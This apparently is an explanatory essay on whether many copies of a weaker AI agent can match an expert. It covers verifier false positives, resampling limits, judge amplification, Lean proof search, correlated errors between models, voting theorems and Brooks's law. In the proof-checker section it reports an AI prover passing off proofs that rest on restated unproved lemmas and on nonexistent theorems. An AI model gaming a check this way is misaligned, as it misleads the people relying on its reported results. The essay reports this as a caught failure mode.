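The verifier's mistakes hardly matter with few attempts, but after about 50 they cause nearly all the remaining errors, and the operator would gain more from a better verifier than from more copies. A verifier that also rejects some correct attempts lowers the accuracy further, since p in the formula becomes the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted.

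An operator can also use the formula to calculate how accurate the verifier must be, and a weaker agent needs a more accurate one. To match an expert who is right 95% of the time, an agent with a p of 1% needs a verifier that accepts no more than about 0.05% of its wrong answers. With a p of 5%, the limit rises to about 0.28%. The agent in the contract example, which produces a sound review 70% of the time, can use a much less accurate check. If the check passes every sound review and no more than 12% of the unsound ones, the reviews it accepts are as reliable as the lawyer's.

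Blind spots make matters worse because on a task where p is zero, every accepted answer is wrong. The coverage formula, with f in place of p, then gives the chance of a false acceptance. If f is 1%, 230 attempts have a 90% chance of producing a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of success per attempt on half its tasks and none on the rest, with f still at 1%. About 80% of the answers it submits are correct with ten attempts per task, but only 46% are with 500, because by then it has produced a wrong answer that passes on nearly every blind spot.

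### Whether resampling can close the gap to a stronger model

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) uses this ceiling to argue that repeated attempts often can't make a weak model as accurate as a strong one. Resampling here means generating attempts until one passes the verifier, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of the weak model's accepted answers that are correct. If a strong model is correct more often than that on a single attempt, the weak model can't match it, however many attempts it makes.

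The experiments used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. Each task comes with a few tests, and other researchers later wrote much more thorough ones. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the thorough tests to judge whether a program was actually correct. They ran at least 200 attempts per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. For several models, even unlimited attempts would not equal one attempt by GPT-4o.

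They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. Even when the attempts themselves carried no penalty, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard task is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the value of a correct one, the best number of attempts for some weak models was zero.

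A later result by Iyengar is compatible with this finding, though it seems to contradict it. On HumanEval, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are closer to being right. Iyengar's result concerns the share of wrong programs that pass, while the earlier finding concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the weak model solves 5% of tasks and the strong one 90%. With those false positive rates, about 78% of the weak model's passing programs are correct, against 97% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes so few wrong programs.

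The argument by Stroebl and colleagues is mathematically sound, but how much it matters depends on the verifier. Most of the effect in their data came from tasks with poor tests, and better tests would raise the ceiling for every model. The argument also applies to a verifier that accepts or rejects each attempt separately, whereas an operator with a pool of attempts can compare them with one another.

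### Amplifying a weak judgement

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, make a more hopeful case based on comparisons. Suppose a model compares one correct and one wrong attempt and picks the correct one 60% of the time. If it repeats the comparison about 65 times and its mistakes are independent, the majority vote will be wrong about 5% of the time. A model that is right 51% of the time could reach the same error rate with several thousand votes.

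Their theorem covers a job done in steps. At each step, the system generates k candidates, critics reject some of them, and the survivors meet in pairs. The chance of choosing a bad candidate is at most

(chance that no candidate is good) + k² × (1 − β)<sup>m</sup> × e<sup>−2rσ²</sup>

β is the chance that a critic rejects a bad candidate, m is the number of critics, r is the number of votes on each pair, and σ is how far the comparison's accuracy exceeds 50% (0.1 for a judge that is right 60% of the time). Extra candidates reduce the first term, and extra judging reduces the second.

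The theorem requires the model to have some minimum chance of producing a good candidate at every step. Critics must never reject a good candidate, although a second version of the theorem allows occasional false rejections, with a penalty. In every pair of a good and a bad candidate, the comparison must favour the good one by at least σ, and repeated votes on the same pair must be independent. The number of steps must also be limited, because errors add up across steps.

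The conditions on the comparison are the most doubtful. A judge that is right 60% of the time on average may be nearly always right on some pairs and nearly always wrong on others. Repeating the comparison then makes its mistakes more certain. Data analysed by Iyengar suggest that this is common. Of about 11,000 wrong answers to mathematics problems, a third were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges.

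Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove that coverage alone does not help with selection. If a model proposes each of 100 possible actions equally often, and only one of them is bad, nearly every proposal is good, but no number of further proposals will help identify the bad one. That information has to come from another source, such as running the code.

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with hidden tests that decide whether a fix is correct. The small model GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of the issues in a single run. With eight attempts per issue, at least one fix was correct for 79.0% of them. The same model then acted as critic and judge without seeing the hidden tests. It compared each pair of fixes in both orders and counted a win only when the two verdicts agreed. The fixes it selected solved 76.4% of the issues. This improvement over a single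 run is 78% of what perfect selection would have achieved, or 75% if both gains are measured from the eight attempts' average of 68.4%.

This is good evidence that a weak model can sometimes both produce the attempts and choose among them. In 89% of the remaining failures, the pool contained no correct fix. Doubling the pool to 16 attempts raised coverage, the share of issues with at least one correct fix, only to 79.2%, so more copies of this model would have added very little. The method also showed no saving over a stronger model. A version with three votes per pair solved 76.2% at $1.10 an issue, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 reportedly solved 76.4% at $1.05. The two costs come from different set-ups, so the comparison is rough. The hidden tests may also pass some faulty fixes, as the original HumanEval tests did.

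Selection worked less well in the four pools of SWE-bench attempts shown in the table. Each pool had eight attempts per issue, and selection used the same simpler method for all four, comparing attempts without critics.

| Model | Average attempt | After selection | Coverage | Share of gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 58% |
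| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 46% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 27% |

For the Gemma pool, choosing the shortest fix did better than the comparisons, at 62.8%. The same rule did very badly on the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B pool, where it solved 29.4%. On a set of programming problems that came with public tests, the AI judges only matched the result of filtering by those tests. In another case, the judge tended to favor wrong answers, so selection gave worse results than no selection.

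In a separate run on the Qwen3.6-27B pool, giving the judge access to the project's code raised the comparison's edge from 0.04 to 0.09 and the share of the gain captured from 24% to 40%, with the same attempts to choose from.

### Dividing a budget between attempts and checks

An operator with a fixed budget has to divide it between making attempts and judging them. Iyengar tested several rules of thumb on published data from seven benchmarks, and each did badly in at least one case. Always using the strongest model lowered the score on the mathematics problems by about 12 percentage points, because small budgets couldn't cover even one attempt by it. Three attempts by a smaller model would have solved 36% of the problems.

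Extra judging helped on one benchmark but not on another. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using nine judgements per answer instead of one raised the success rate by 4.8 points when the pool held 64 attempts. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the change was between −0.3 and +0.1 points. Taking a majority vote of the judges on GPQA led to fewer wrong answers and more correct ones being accepted. On MATH-500, it led to 5% more wrong answers being accepted and only 3% more correct ones, because many of the wrong answers were accepted by most of the judges. Extra judging lowers the accuracy of accepted answers whenever it increases the number of wrong answers accepted by a larger factor than the number of correct ones.

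A strict check can also lower the success rate when there are few attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, one agent solved 32.5% of issues with a single unchecked attempt. Adding an AI verifier reduced that to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. With four or more attempts, a fairly strict check was worthwhile.

Iyengar recommends running a small trial, typically with 8 to 64 attempts per task, and marking each result as correct or wrong. A program called SPLIT then estimates how p and f vary between tasks and picks the best plan for the budget. On new tasks, its best versions came within 0.7 points of the best plan in hindsight. The trial has to resemble the real job, and marking the results may take an expert. The operator also has to repeat the trial after changing the model, since the verifier may accept a new model's mistakes more or less often.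 Stopping at the first accepted attempt requires no trial and gave about the same success rate for 5% to 25% less money.

### Proof checkers

Mathematics has a verifier with a false positive rate close to zero: a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. A weak agent can produce thousands of bad proofs without any being accepted, so success depends almost entirely on coverage. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the question the mathematician meant to ask.

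In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) used Lean to work on open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Their best agent attempted 353 formal statements and resolved nine. Two of the questions had been open for 56 years. Each solved problem cost a few hundred dollars, but the total cost was much higher because it included the 344 statements the agent didn't resolve.

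The strict check mattered because a hurried human reader or an AI judge might have accepted some of the failed proofs. The agent often rested a proof on an unproved supporting result that restated the problem in slightly different words. It also relied on supposedly well-known theorems that did not exist. In addition, it proved two statements in which "density" had a different meaning from the one intended in the original questions, and it solved both again after the researchers corrected the wording.

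In the best agent, ten copies of a prover built on Gemini 3.1 Pro shared a database of partial proofs, a cheaper model ranked those proofs by promise, and a specialised program called AlphaProof filled in gaps. Tsoukalas and colleagues compared it with a basic agent whose copies shared nothing. Each copy wrote part of a proof, read Lean's error messages, revised its work and left notes for its next session. The search ended as soon as one copy succeeded.

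The basic agent also solved all nine problems, so plain repetition with a perfect verifier was enough to reproduce every success of the elaborate agent. The elaborate agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest problems, but it cost about twice as much as the basic one on most of the others. The comparison favours the elaborate agent in one respect, because it includes only problems that agent had already solved. The basic agent might have solved others among the 344.

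Replacing the underlying model made far more difference than simplifying the agent. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the basic agent with two weaker models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 100 attempts and a limit of 24 hours. Neither solved any of the nine problems. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem would fail 100 times in a row more than a third of the time, so 100 failures on one problem don't prove that a model can't solve it. But the weaker models failed on all nine, so their chances on most of them must have been very low.

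Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements come from seven numbered problems, and that the agent unambiguously resolved four of these. For the other three, it settled only some of the parts, a variant, or one reading of an ambiguous term.

A harder test used 68 conjectures that Bloom chose for their difficulty and mathematical interest. Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture with a budget of $300. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five.

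GPT-6 Astra's results varied greatly by conjecture. It resolved one conjecture in all six of its attempts and another in all four. It resolved a third conjecture in two of four attempts, and two more in one of three attempts each. It completed 172 attempts on 56 others, two to five on each, and resolved none. Two to five failures are too few to estimate the success rate on any single conjecture precisely, but 172 failures without a success suggest that the average rate across the 56 is below about 2%. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test.

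## Checking whether the copies make the same mistakes

A proof checker rejects bad proofs even if all the copies made the same error. Few jobs have such a strict verifier. Without one, an operator can take a vote or average the copies' estimates, but these methods correct mistakes only if the copies make different ones.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result about voting in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes the theorem, which assumes that a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, above 50%, and the votes are independent, so learning that one voter is right doesn't change the odds for another. If these assumptions hold, the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd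 sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. The majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time with 101 voters.

Adding two voters to a majority vote can change the result only when a single vote decides it. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the deciding voter is wrong and both new voters are right with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144. The deciding voter is right and both new voters are wrong with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. The new voters therefore correct a wrong result more often than they overturn a right one.

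Keeping voters apart doesn't make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who vote in secret may still have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same faulty method. A more realistic version of the theorem allows for cases that mislead most voters. In that version, as the group grows, its accuracy levels off below 100%, at the share of cases in which the shared evidence points to the right answer.

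Copies of one agent fit this version well because the software picks words at random separately for each copy, which makes their attempts at any single question independent. But the success rate differs from question to question, and a vote returns whichever answer the model gives most often. If an agent is right 60% of the time on every two-option question, a vote among 101 copies will be right 98% of the time. An agent that is right 95% of the time on three-fifths of the questions and 7.5% of the time on the rest also averages 60%. Voting leaves that agent at 60%, although almost every pool of 101 attempts contains the right answer.

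Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 small models in teams of up to 30 copies. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the share of problems that at least one copy solved rose from 34.3% with one copy to 54.4% with 30, but accuracy from voting barely rose. When the copies saw one another's answers and revised their own, accuracy in teams of five rose from 34.1% to 61.9%. The improvement was the same with one teammate as with 29. Much of it probably came from a second chance to think, because the first-round instructions told most models to answer before reasoning. Other researchers have found larger gains from voting with models that reason first, whose mistakes vary more between attempts.

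### Galton's ox

The best-known evidence for averaging comes from a cattle show in Plymouth, England, where visitors guessed how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. In *Vox Populi* (1907), the statistician Francis Galton analysed 787 of the entries and reported a middle guess of 1,207 lb, 0.8% above the actual dressed weight of 1,198 lb.

Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's worksheets and found copying errors. The ox weighed 1,197 lb. The middle guess was 1,208 lb, and the mean guess was exactly right. That exact match involved some luck. Individual guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, so the mean of 787 independent and unbiased guesses would typically miss by a pound or two.

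Many of the people in the ox contest may also have been experts. Perry-Coste (1907), in a letter to *Nature* titled *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, wrote that most entrants in such competitions were probably butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle. One local butcher's son, not yet thirteen, was already among the best judges in his district. Galton replied that 800 entrants were too many to be mostly experts and that some of the guesses were wild, but he admitted he had no facts to test this. We therefore can't tell from the contest whether a crowd of amateurs would have done as well as one good butcher.

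### Page's identity

The social scientist Scott Page, in *Diverse Teams*, describes the effect of averaging with an equation:

crowd error = average individual error − diversity

Crowd error is the squared error of the mean estimate. Average individual error is the mean of the members' squared errors, and diversity is the mean squared distance between each estimate and the crowd's mean. Suppose the true value is 100 and two copies estimate 90 and 130. Their squared errors are 100 and 900, which average 500. Their mean is 110, and each estimate is 20 away from it, so diversity is 400. Subtracting diversity from average individual error gives a crowd error of 500 − 400 = 100, which is the square of the mean's error of 10.

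For Galton's ox, Page gives the crowd a squared error of 2, which is the average individual squared error of 5,410 minus a diversity of 5,408. The standard deviation that Wallis quotes implies a diversity of about 3,830, so Page's figures don't match the original entries, but nearly all the individual error cancels with either set of numbers.

The equation holds for any set of numbers, so it isn't evidence that crowds are wise. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, an essay on the website LessWrong, objects that the equation is a rearrangement of a standard statistical formula and gives no reason to defer to the majority. More disagreement doesn't necessarily make the crowd more accurate, either. If a third copy estimates 400, diversity rises from 400 to about 19,000, but the mean is now 207 and the crowd is off by 107 instead of 10.

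The equation also compares the crowd with its average member, but a client wants to know how the crowd compares with an expert. Page cites a study of 28,000 forecasts by professional economists, in which the mean forecast was 21% better than the average economist's. That doesn't show whether it was also better than the best economist's.

### How many independent copies a group is worth

Correlation limits how much averaging can achieve. Suppose each of N copies has an error with variance σ² (the square of its standard deviation), and the errors of any two copies have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors has N terms of σ², one for each copy, and N(N − 1) terms of rσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

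variance of the average = (σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

With M independent copies, the variance would be σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of copies:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

As N grows, M approaches 1/r. At r = 0.3, no number of copies is worth more than 3.3 independent ones.

| Correlation r | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
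| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns that the limit of 1/r assumes every pair is equally correlated. A group can exceed that limit if each new member comes from a new, unrelated cluster, but an operator who only adds copies of the same agent adds no new clusters.

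Averaging the copies' answers removes scatter, the part of the error that changes from one attempt to the next. It leaves bias, the part that every copy shares. A model's bias usually differs between questions. It may estimate one town's population much too high and another's much too low, so its errors can average out to zero across many questions even though its copies are all wrong in the same direction on each one.

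Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how much error copies of a model share on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Shared bias accounted for about 87% of the squared error, and averaging the copies' answers reduced the typical error by only about 6%. A single copy came within a factor of ten of the reference answer on 31.6% of the questions, and the average of 30 copies did so on 33.4%. At least one of the 30 copies was that close on 57.3% of the questions, but averaging doesn't identify which one. Fortuna and Bertalanič also found that some of the reference answers were implausible, which would make the models look more biased than they are.

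The effective number can mislead when copies vote. Suppose an agent is right 55% of the time on half of a set of two-option questions and 95% of the time on the other half. The correlation between two copies' mistakes across the whole set is about 0.21, so by this measure any number of copies is worth at most five independent voters. Yet the majority vote of 1,001 copies would almost always be correct on both halves, because the right answer is the more common one on every question. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that the error remaining in a very large vote is the probability that shared circumstances push each voter's accuracy below 50%. To forecast a large vote, an operator should therefore use the trial from the previous section to count the tasks on which the most common answer is wrong.

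Correlation also changes the result in the contract example, where the merged lists of two copies beat the lawyer when the copies' misses were independent. If the misses have a correlation of 0.3, both copies miss the same clause 1.1% of the time, and the merged list is complete for only 89% of contracts, compared with 95% for the lawyer. The two copies match the lawyer only if the correlation is below about 0.12.

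### Correlations between AI models

Mixing models from different companies may not prevent shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

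Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. This gives weaker models a small advantage, since their mistakes overlap less, but it doesn't help identical copies. Shared mistakes also affect verifiers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marking model usually overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted the wrong answers that both had chosen.

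*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)).

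The nine-judge panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong one time in eleven. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving more weight to the better judges hardly helped. Some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most human labellers read differently.

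Error correlation varies a lot by task. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models from different companies (Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek) made trading calls, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, while independent voters of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports correlations from about 0.24 to 0.85 between models of different families. These are correlations between the models' underlying tendencies to err, so they aren't directly comparable with Kohli's figure. If each agent is wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote among infinitely many agents would still be wrong between 4% and 18% of the time, depending on the correlation. At the lowest correlation, a mixed committee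 could match an expert who is right 95% of the time.

### Boosting

In *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990), the computer scientist Robert Schapire proved that weak predictors can be combined into a strong one. A weak learner is a training method that produces rules only slightly better than guessing. Schapire showed how to turn any such method into one that is as accurate as the user wants, a technique now known as boosting.

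Schapire's method trains three rules. The first learns from ordinary examples. The second learns from a set in which the first rule gets exactly half the examples wrong, so copying the first rule would be no better than guessing. The third learns only from examples on which the first two disagree. The three then vote. If each rule has an error rate of e on the kind of examples it was trained on, the vote's error rate is at most 3e² − 2e³, the same as for three independent voters. An error rate of 40% falls to 35%. Repeating the process, with combined rules in place of single ones, lowers it to 28%, 20%, 10% and then below 3%, using 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 rules in total.

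Boosting therefore gets the benefit of independence by choosing what each rule learns from. It needs labelled answers to identify the examples that earlier rules got wrong, and it has to train a new rule on those mistakes. Identical copies have fixed weights, so running another one involves no learning. An operator with a large set of labelled examples could retrain some of the copies on the failures of others, or put corrected failures in their instructions, but the copies would then no longer be identical. The proof also requires every new rule to do better than guessing on the examples that earlier rules got wrong. If the agent can't do this even after retraining, the guarantee fails.

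### The Hong–Page theorem

Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that a varied group can beat a group of the best individuals. Their paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, describes a simulated search for the highest of 2,000 random values from 0 to 100, arranged in a circle. Each solver has three step lengths between 1 and 12 and moves whenever one of its steps leads to a higher value. When it gets stuck, another group member continues from the same position, and the search ends when no member can find a higher value.

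Groups of ten solvers picked at random averaged about 94.5, while groups of the ten best individual solvers averaged about 92.6. The best solvers tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also prove a theorem, which assumes that no solver always finds the best position, but that wherever the group might get stuck, some solver in the population can improve on the result. They compare a large random group with the best individuals from a much larger pool. As that pool grows, it contains more copies of the best solver, until the "best" group consists entirely of them. These copies all get stuck at the same positions, while the random group almost certainly includes a solver that can continue.

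In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson gave a counterexample to the theorem as Hong and Page had stated it. Thompson argued that the corrected version is close to trivial, because copies of one solver obviously can't help one another and the assumptions guarantee that the random group can always progress. Thompson also attributed the simulation's result to randomness rather than diversity. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends the criticism and argues that groups can't solve problems without ability.

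Defenders have replied to both points. Daniel Kuehn argued in 2017 that a theorem can be useful even if its conclusion follows easily from its assumptions. Daniel Singer reran the simulation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) and found that groups chosen for their different step lengths did better than random groups. But Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues reported the same year that groups of the best solvers could win when nearby positions had similar values. In that case, a method that works well in one place is likely to work well elsewhere, as is usually true of expertise.

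Thompson seems right that the theorem doesn't show that diversity usually beats ability. But the part Thompson found trivial applies directly to AI agents, because the losing team in the theorem is a team of copies. The theorem is less helpful about how a varied team should choose its answer, because every solver in the model can see exactly how high each position is, which gives the group a perfect verifier. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that this setting differs formally from choosing among language models' answers. There is some evidence that diversity can help without a verifier. Page cites a 2013 study in which varied, weaker programs voted on moves in the board game Go and outplayed a team of variants of the best program.

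### Crowds against human experts

In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played one game over the internet against the World, a team of more than 50,000 people. The team had a day to vote on each move and played the one with the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but later said no other game had taken as much effort.

Strong players guided the World. Four young experts published recommendations before each vote, and other strong players, including grandmasters, contributed analysis. One of the four, the 15-year-old American Irina Krush, combined ideas from a public forum with computer analysis, and the voters chose her recommendation for nearly every move from the tenth to the fiftieth. Thousands of amateurs may have helped search for good moves, but experts did much of the selection. The game is therefore poor evidence that a vote among mediocre players can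 nearly match a champion, and better evidence for the value of one strong coordinator with many helpers.

From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a forecasting contest on world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. After the first year, it put the most accurate 2%, about 60 people, in small teams of about 12 and called them superforecasters. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that these teams were 15% to 30% more accurate than prediction markets, in which larger numbers of ordinary forecasters traded on the outcomes.

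In its first year, before it had identified any superforecasters, the project combined ordinary forecasters' estimates well enough to beat the official control group by 60%. It gave more weight to people with good records, then moved the average closer to 0% or 100%. Moving the average makes sense if people have different evidence. If several forecasters each reach 70% for separate reasons, all their evidence together may justify 85%. Copies that have read the same documents and all estimate 70% have only one set of reasons, so moving their average to 85% would make it overconfident. Giving more weight to copies with better records wouldn't help either, because they are all equally skilled.

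### The Flag Game

Giving copies different evidence makes them less alike, but they then have to combine that evidence. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) studies how they do this. In the game, each agent sees only a small piece of a country's flag. In the main version, the software repeatedly picks two agents at random, and one tells the other which country it thinks the flag belongs to. Each agent remembers up to eight messages and can change its answer.

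Pavlova and Tanaka ran groups of 4 to 128 copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Average accuracy was highest with 16 agents and lower in the largest groups. In one run with the French flag, a group of four lacked decisive evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru. Both flags have vertical bands with white next to red, so a piece of the French flag without blue can suggest either country.

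A simplified mathematical model explains part of this pattern. It assumes that some agents see a piece that points clearly to the right country, others see one that points clearly to a particular wrong country, and the rest can't tell and copy what they hear. With one set of values that Pavlova and Tanaka use, about 29% of pieces point clearly to the right country and 16% to the wrong one. As the group grows from four agents to 16, the chance that nobody has clear evidence for the right country falls from 25% to 0.4%, but the chance that at least one agent has clear evidence for the wrong country rises from 50% to 94%. Agents with clear evidence rarely change their minds, so a large group tends to have two permanent camps that keep persuading everyone else.

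In an interview for *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams* (Engelland, 2026), Pavlova compared the split to the way people in large groups talk mostly to those who already agree with them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the software chose each pair at random.

Large groups were less likely than small ones to agree on a wrong answer. A split can be better than a false consensus because the operator can see that something is wrong. The peak at 16 depends on this game and this way of communicating, so it isn't a general limit on team size. An operator who holds all 64 pieces of evidence could also show them to one agent. Agents need to talk to each other only when there is too much evidence for one to read.

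### What different prompts, models and information can change

Different prompts do little to restore independence. Kohli tried three versions of the instructions, two settings for how randomly the models choose words, and asking the models to reason step by step. The nine judges were still worth between about 2.0 and 2.5 independent ones. More randomness makes copies disagree more often, but it mainly adds scatter that averaging removes, and the shared bias remains. A prompt can help more when it supplies something the model lacks, such as a list of clauses it tends to overlook.

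Using different models helps more, though not reliably. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an earlier paper by Fortuna and Bertalanič, found that, across 44 experimental conditions, only teams of different models escaped a hard limit on their effective size. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's later tests, a team of five different small models beat each of its members on Fermi problems. On questions with a single right answer, mixed teams beat their average member but not their strongest one. The best teams of eight in the Flag Game combined GPT-4o with GPT-5.4. The two models identified flags about equally well alone but made different kinds of mistakes. Mixing models is most promising when they are about equally good, since a much weaker member adds more errors than it corrects.

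Giving the copies different information has the most potential to keep them from making the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient. If the tests are independent and each is right more often than not, the group becomes more likely to be right as doctors are added. Copies of an agent can similarly run different experiments, search different records or check a result by unrelated methods. But they still use the same model to interpret what they find, so if one copy tends to misread a certain kind of test result, the others will too.

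An operator can measure how independent the copies' mistakes are by giving them tasks with known answers. In the contract example, two copies match the lawyer if they both miss the same clause less than about 0.5% of the time. To be 95% confident of that, the client would need to test them on about 600 risky clauses, or 60 contracts, and find no shared misses. At $2,000 per contract, having the lawyer label them would cost $120,000, which makes sense only for a client with many more contracts to review.

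## Counting the cost of dividing the work

In voting and averaging, every copy does the whole job. If the job is too big for one copy or would take it too long, the operator has to divide it, which creates extra work. The computer scientist Fred Brooks described this extra work after managing the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM mainframes, in the 1960s. More than 1,000 people worked on OS/360 at its peak, and Brooks put the total effort at about 5,000 person-years.

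### Brooks's law

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks argues that managers wrongly treat people and months as interchangeable. Twelve people for one month cost the same as one person for twelve months, but they may get much less done, depending on the task.

Some tasks, such as picking cotton, divide perfectly. The workers don't need to talk to one another, so doubling their number halves the time. Other tasks don't divide at all. A pregnancy takes nine months and can't be shared among several women, and Brooks thought that much debugging was similar, because its steps have to happen in order. A third kind of task divides into parts, but the people working on them have to communicate, so doubling the number of workers cuts the time by less than half. In the fourth kind, the parts depend on one another in so many ways that adding people eventually makes the job longer, because communication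 takes more time than the division saves. Brooks put large software systems in this group.

Brooks identifies three ways that adding people to a project increases the total work. Newcomers need training in the project's technology, goals and plan, which also takes up an experienced colleague's time. The manager has to divide the work again, which wastes some of what people have already done and lengthens testing. Finally, more people have to communicate with each other. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, n people have n(n − 1)/2 lines of communication, so 5 people have 10 and 50 people have 1,225.

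A simple formula follows from this description. Suppose a job contains W days of work, each worker needs t days of training, and each pair of workers uses up c days of working time on coordination. If n workers share all of this equally, they finish in

time = W/n + t + c(n − 1)/2

If a job takes 100 days of work, plus two days of training per worker and half a day of coordination per pair, five workers finish in 23 days, 20 in about 12, and 50 in about 16. The fastest team has √(2W/c) members, where W is the days of work and c is the coordination time per pair, which gives 20 here. Removing training would save every team two days but leave the best size at 20. Cutting coordination time per pair to a quarter would double the best size to 40.

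Training matters more when a project is already late. In an example from Brooks, three programmers have four months to do 12 person-months of work, and the first quarter of it takes two months instead of one. If the other estimates were right, nine person-months remain, with two months to do them. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, so the team completes only two person-months of the planned work that month. Five trained people then have one month to do at least seven person-months of work, and they miss the deadline.

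Brooks concludes that the project finishes as late as if nobody had joined. Training alone wouldn't cause that much delay. After training, five people could do the remaining seven person-months of work in 1.4 months and finish 4.4 months after the start, while the original three would have needed five months. For the newcomers to save no time, dividing the work again and testing it for longer must add another three person-months. That is plausible for software whose parts are closely connected, but Brooks gives no figures for this extra work.

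Brooks's law states that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". According to Steve McConnell's *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999), Brooks called this an outrageous oversimplification, but twenty years later still considered it "the best zeroth order approximation to the truth". Abdel-Hamid and Madnick concluded that adding people always makes a late project more expensive but doesn't always make it later. A 2019 column in *Communications of the ACM* argues that the law describes only bad management and that a competent manager can rescue a project by expanding the team.

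### The surgical team

A decision in the OS/360 project resembled a choice between numbers and skill. Brooks had to decide who would write the specifications, which described how the system would behave for its users. The manager of ten system architects said they would need ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of 150 programmers promised to finish on time, with the architects coordinating. Brooks gave the job to the programmers. They finished three months late, the quality was much lower, and Brooks estimates that the incoherent design added a year to debugging. This is one manager's recollection, and there is no way to know how the project would have gone with the architects in charge.

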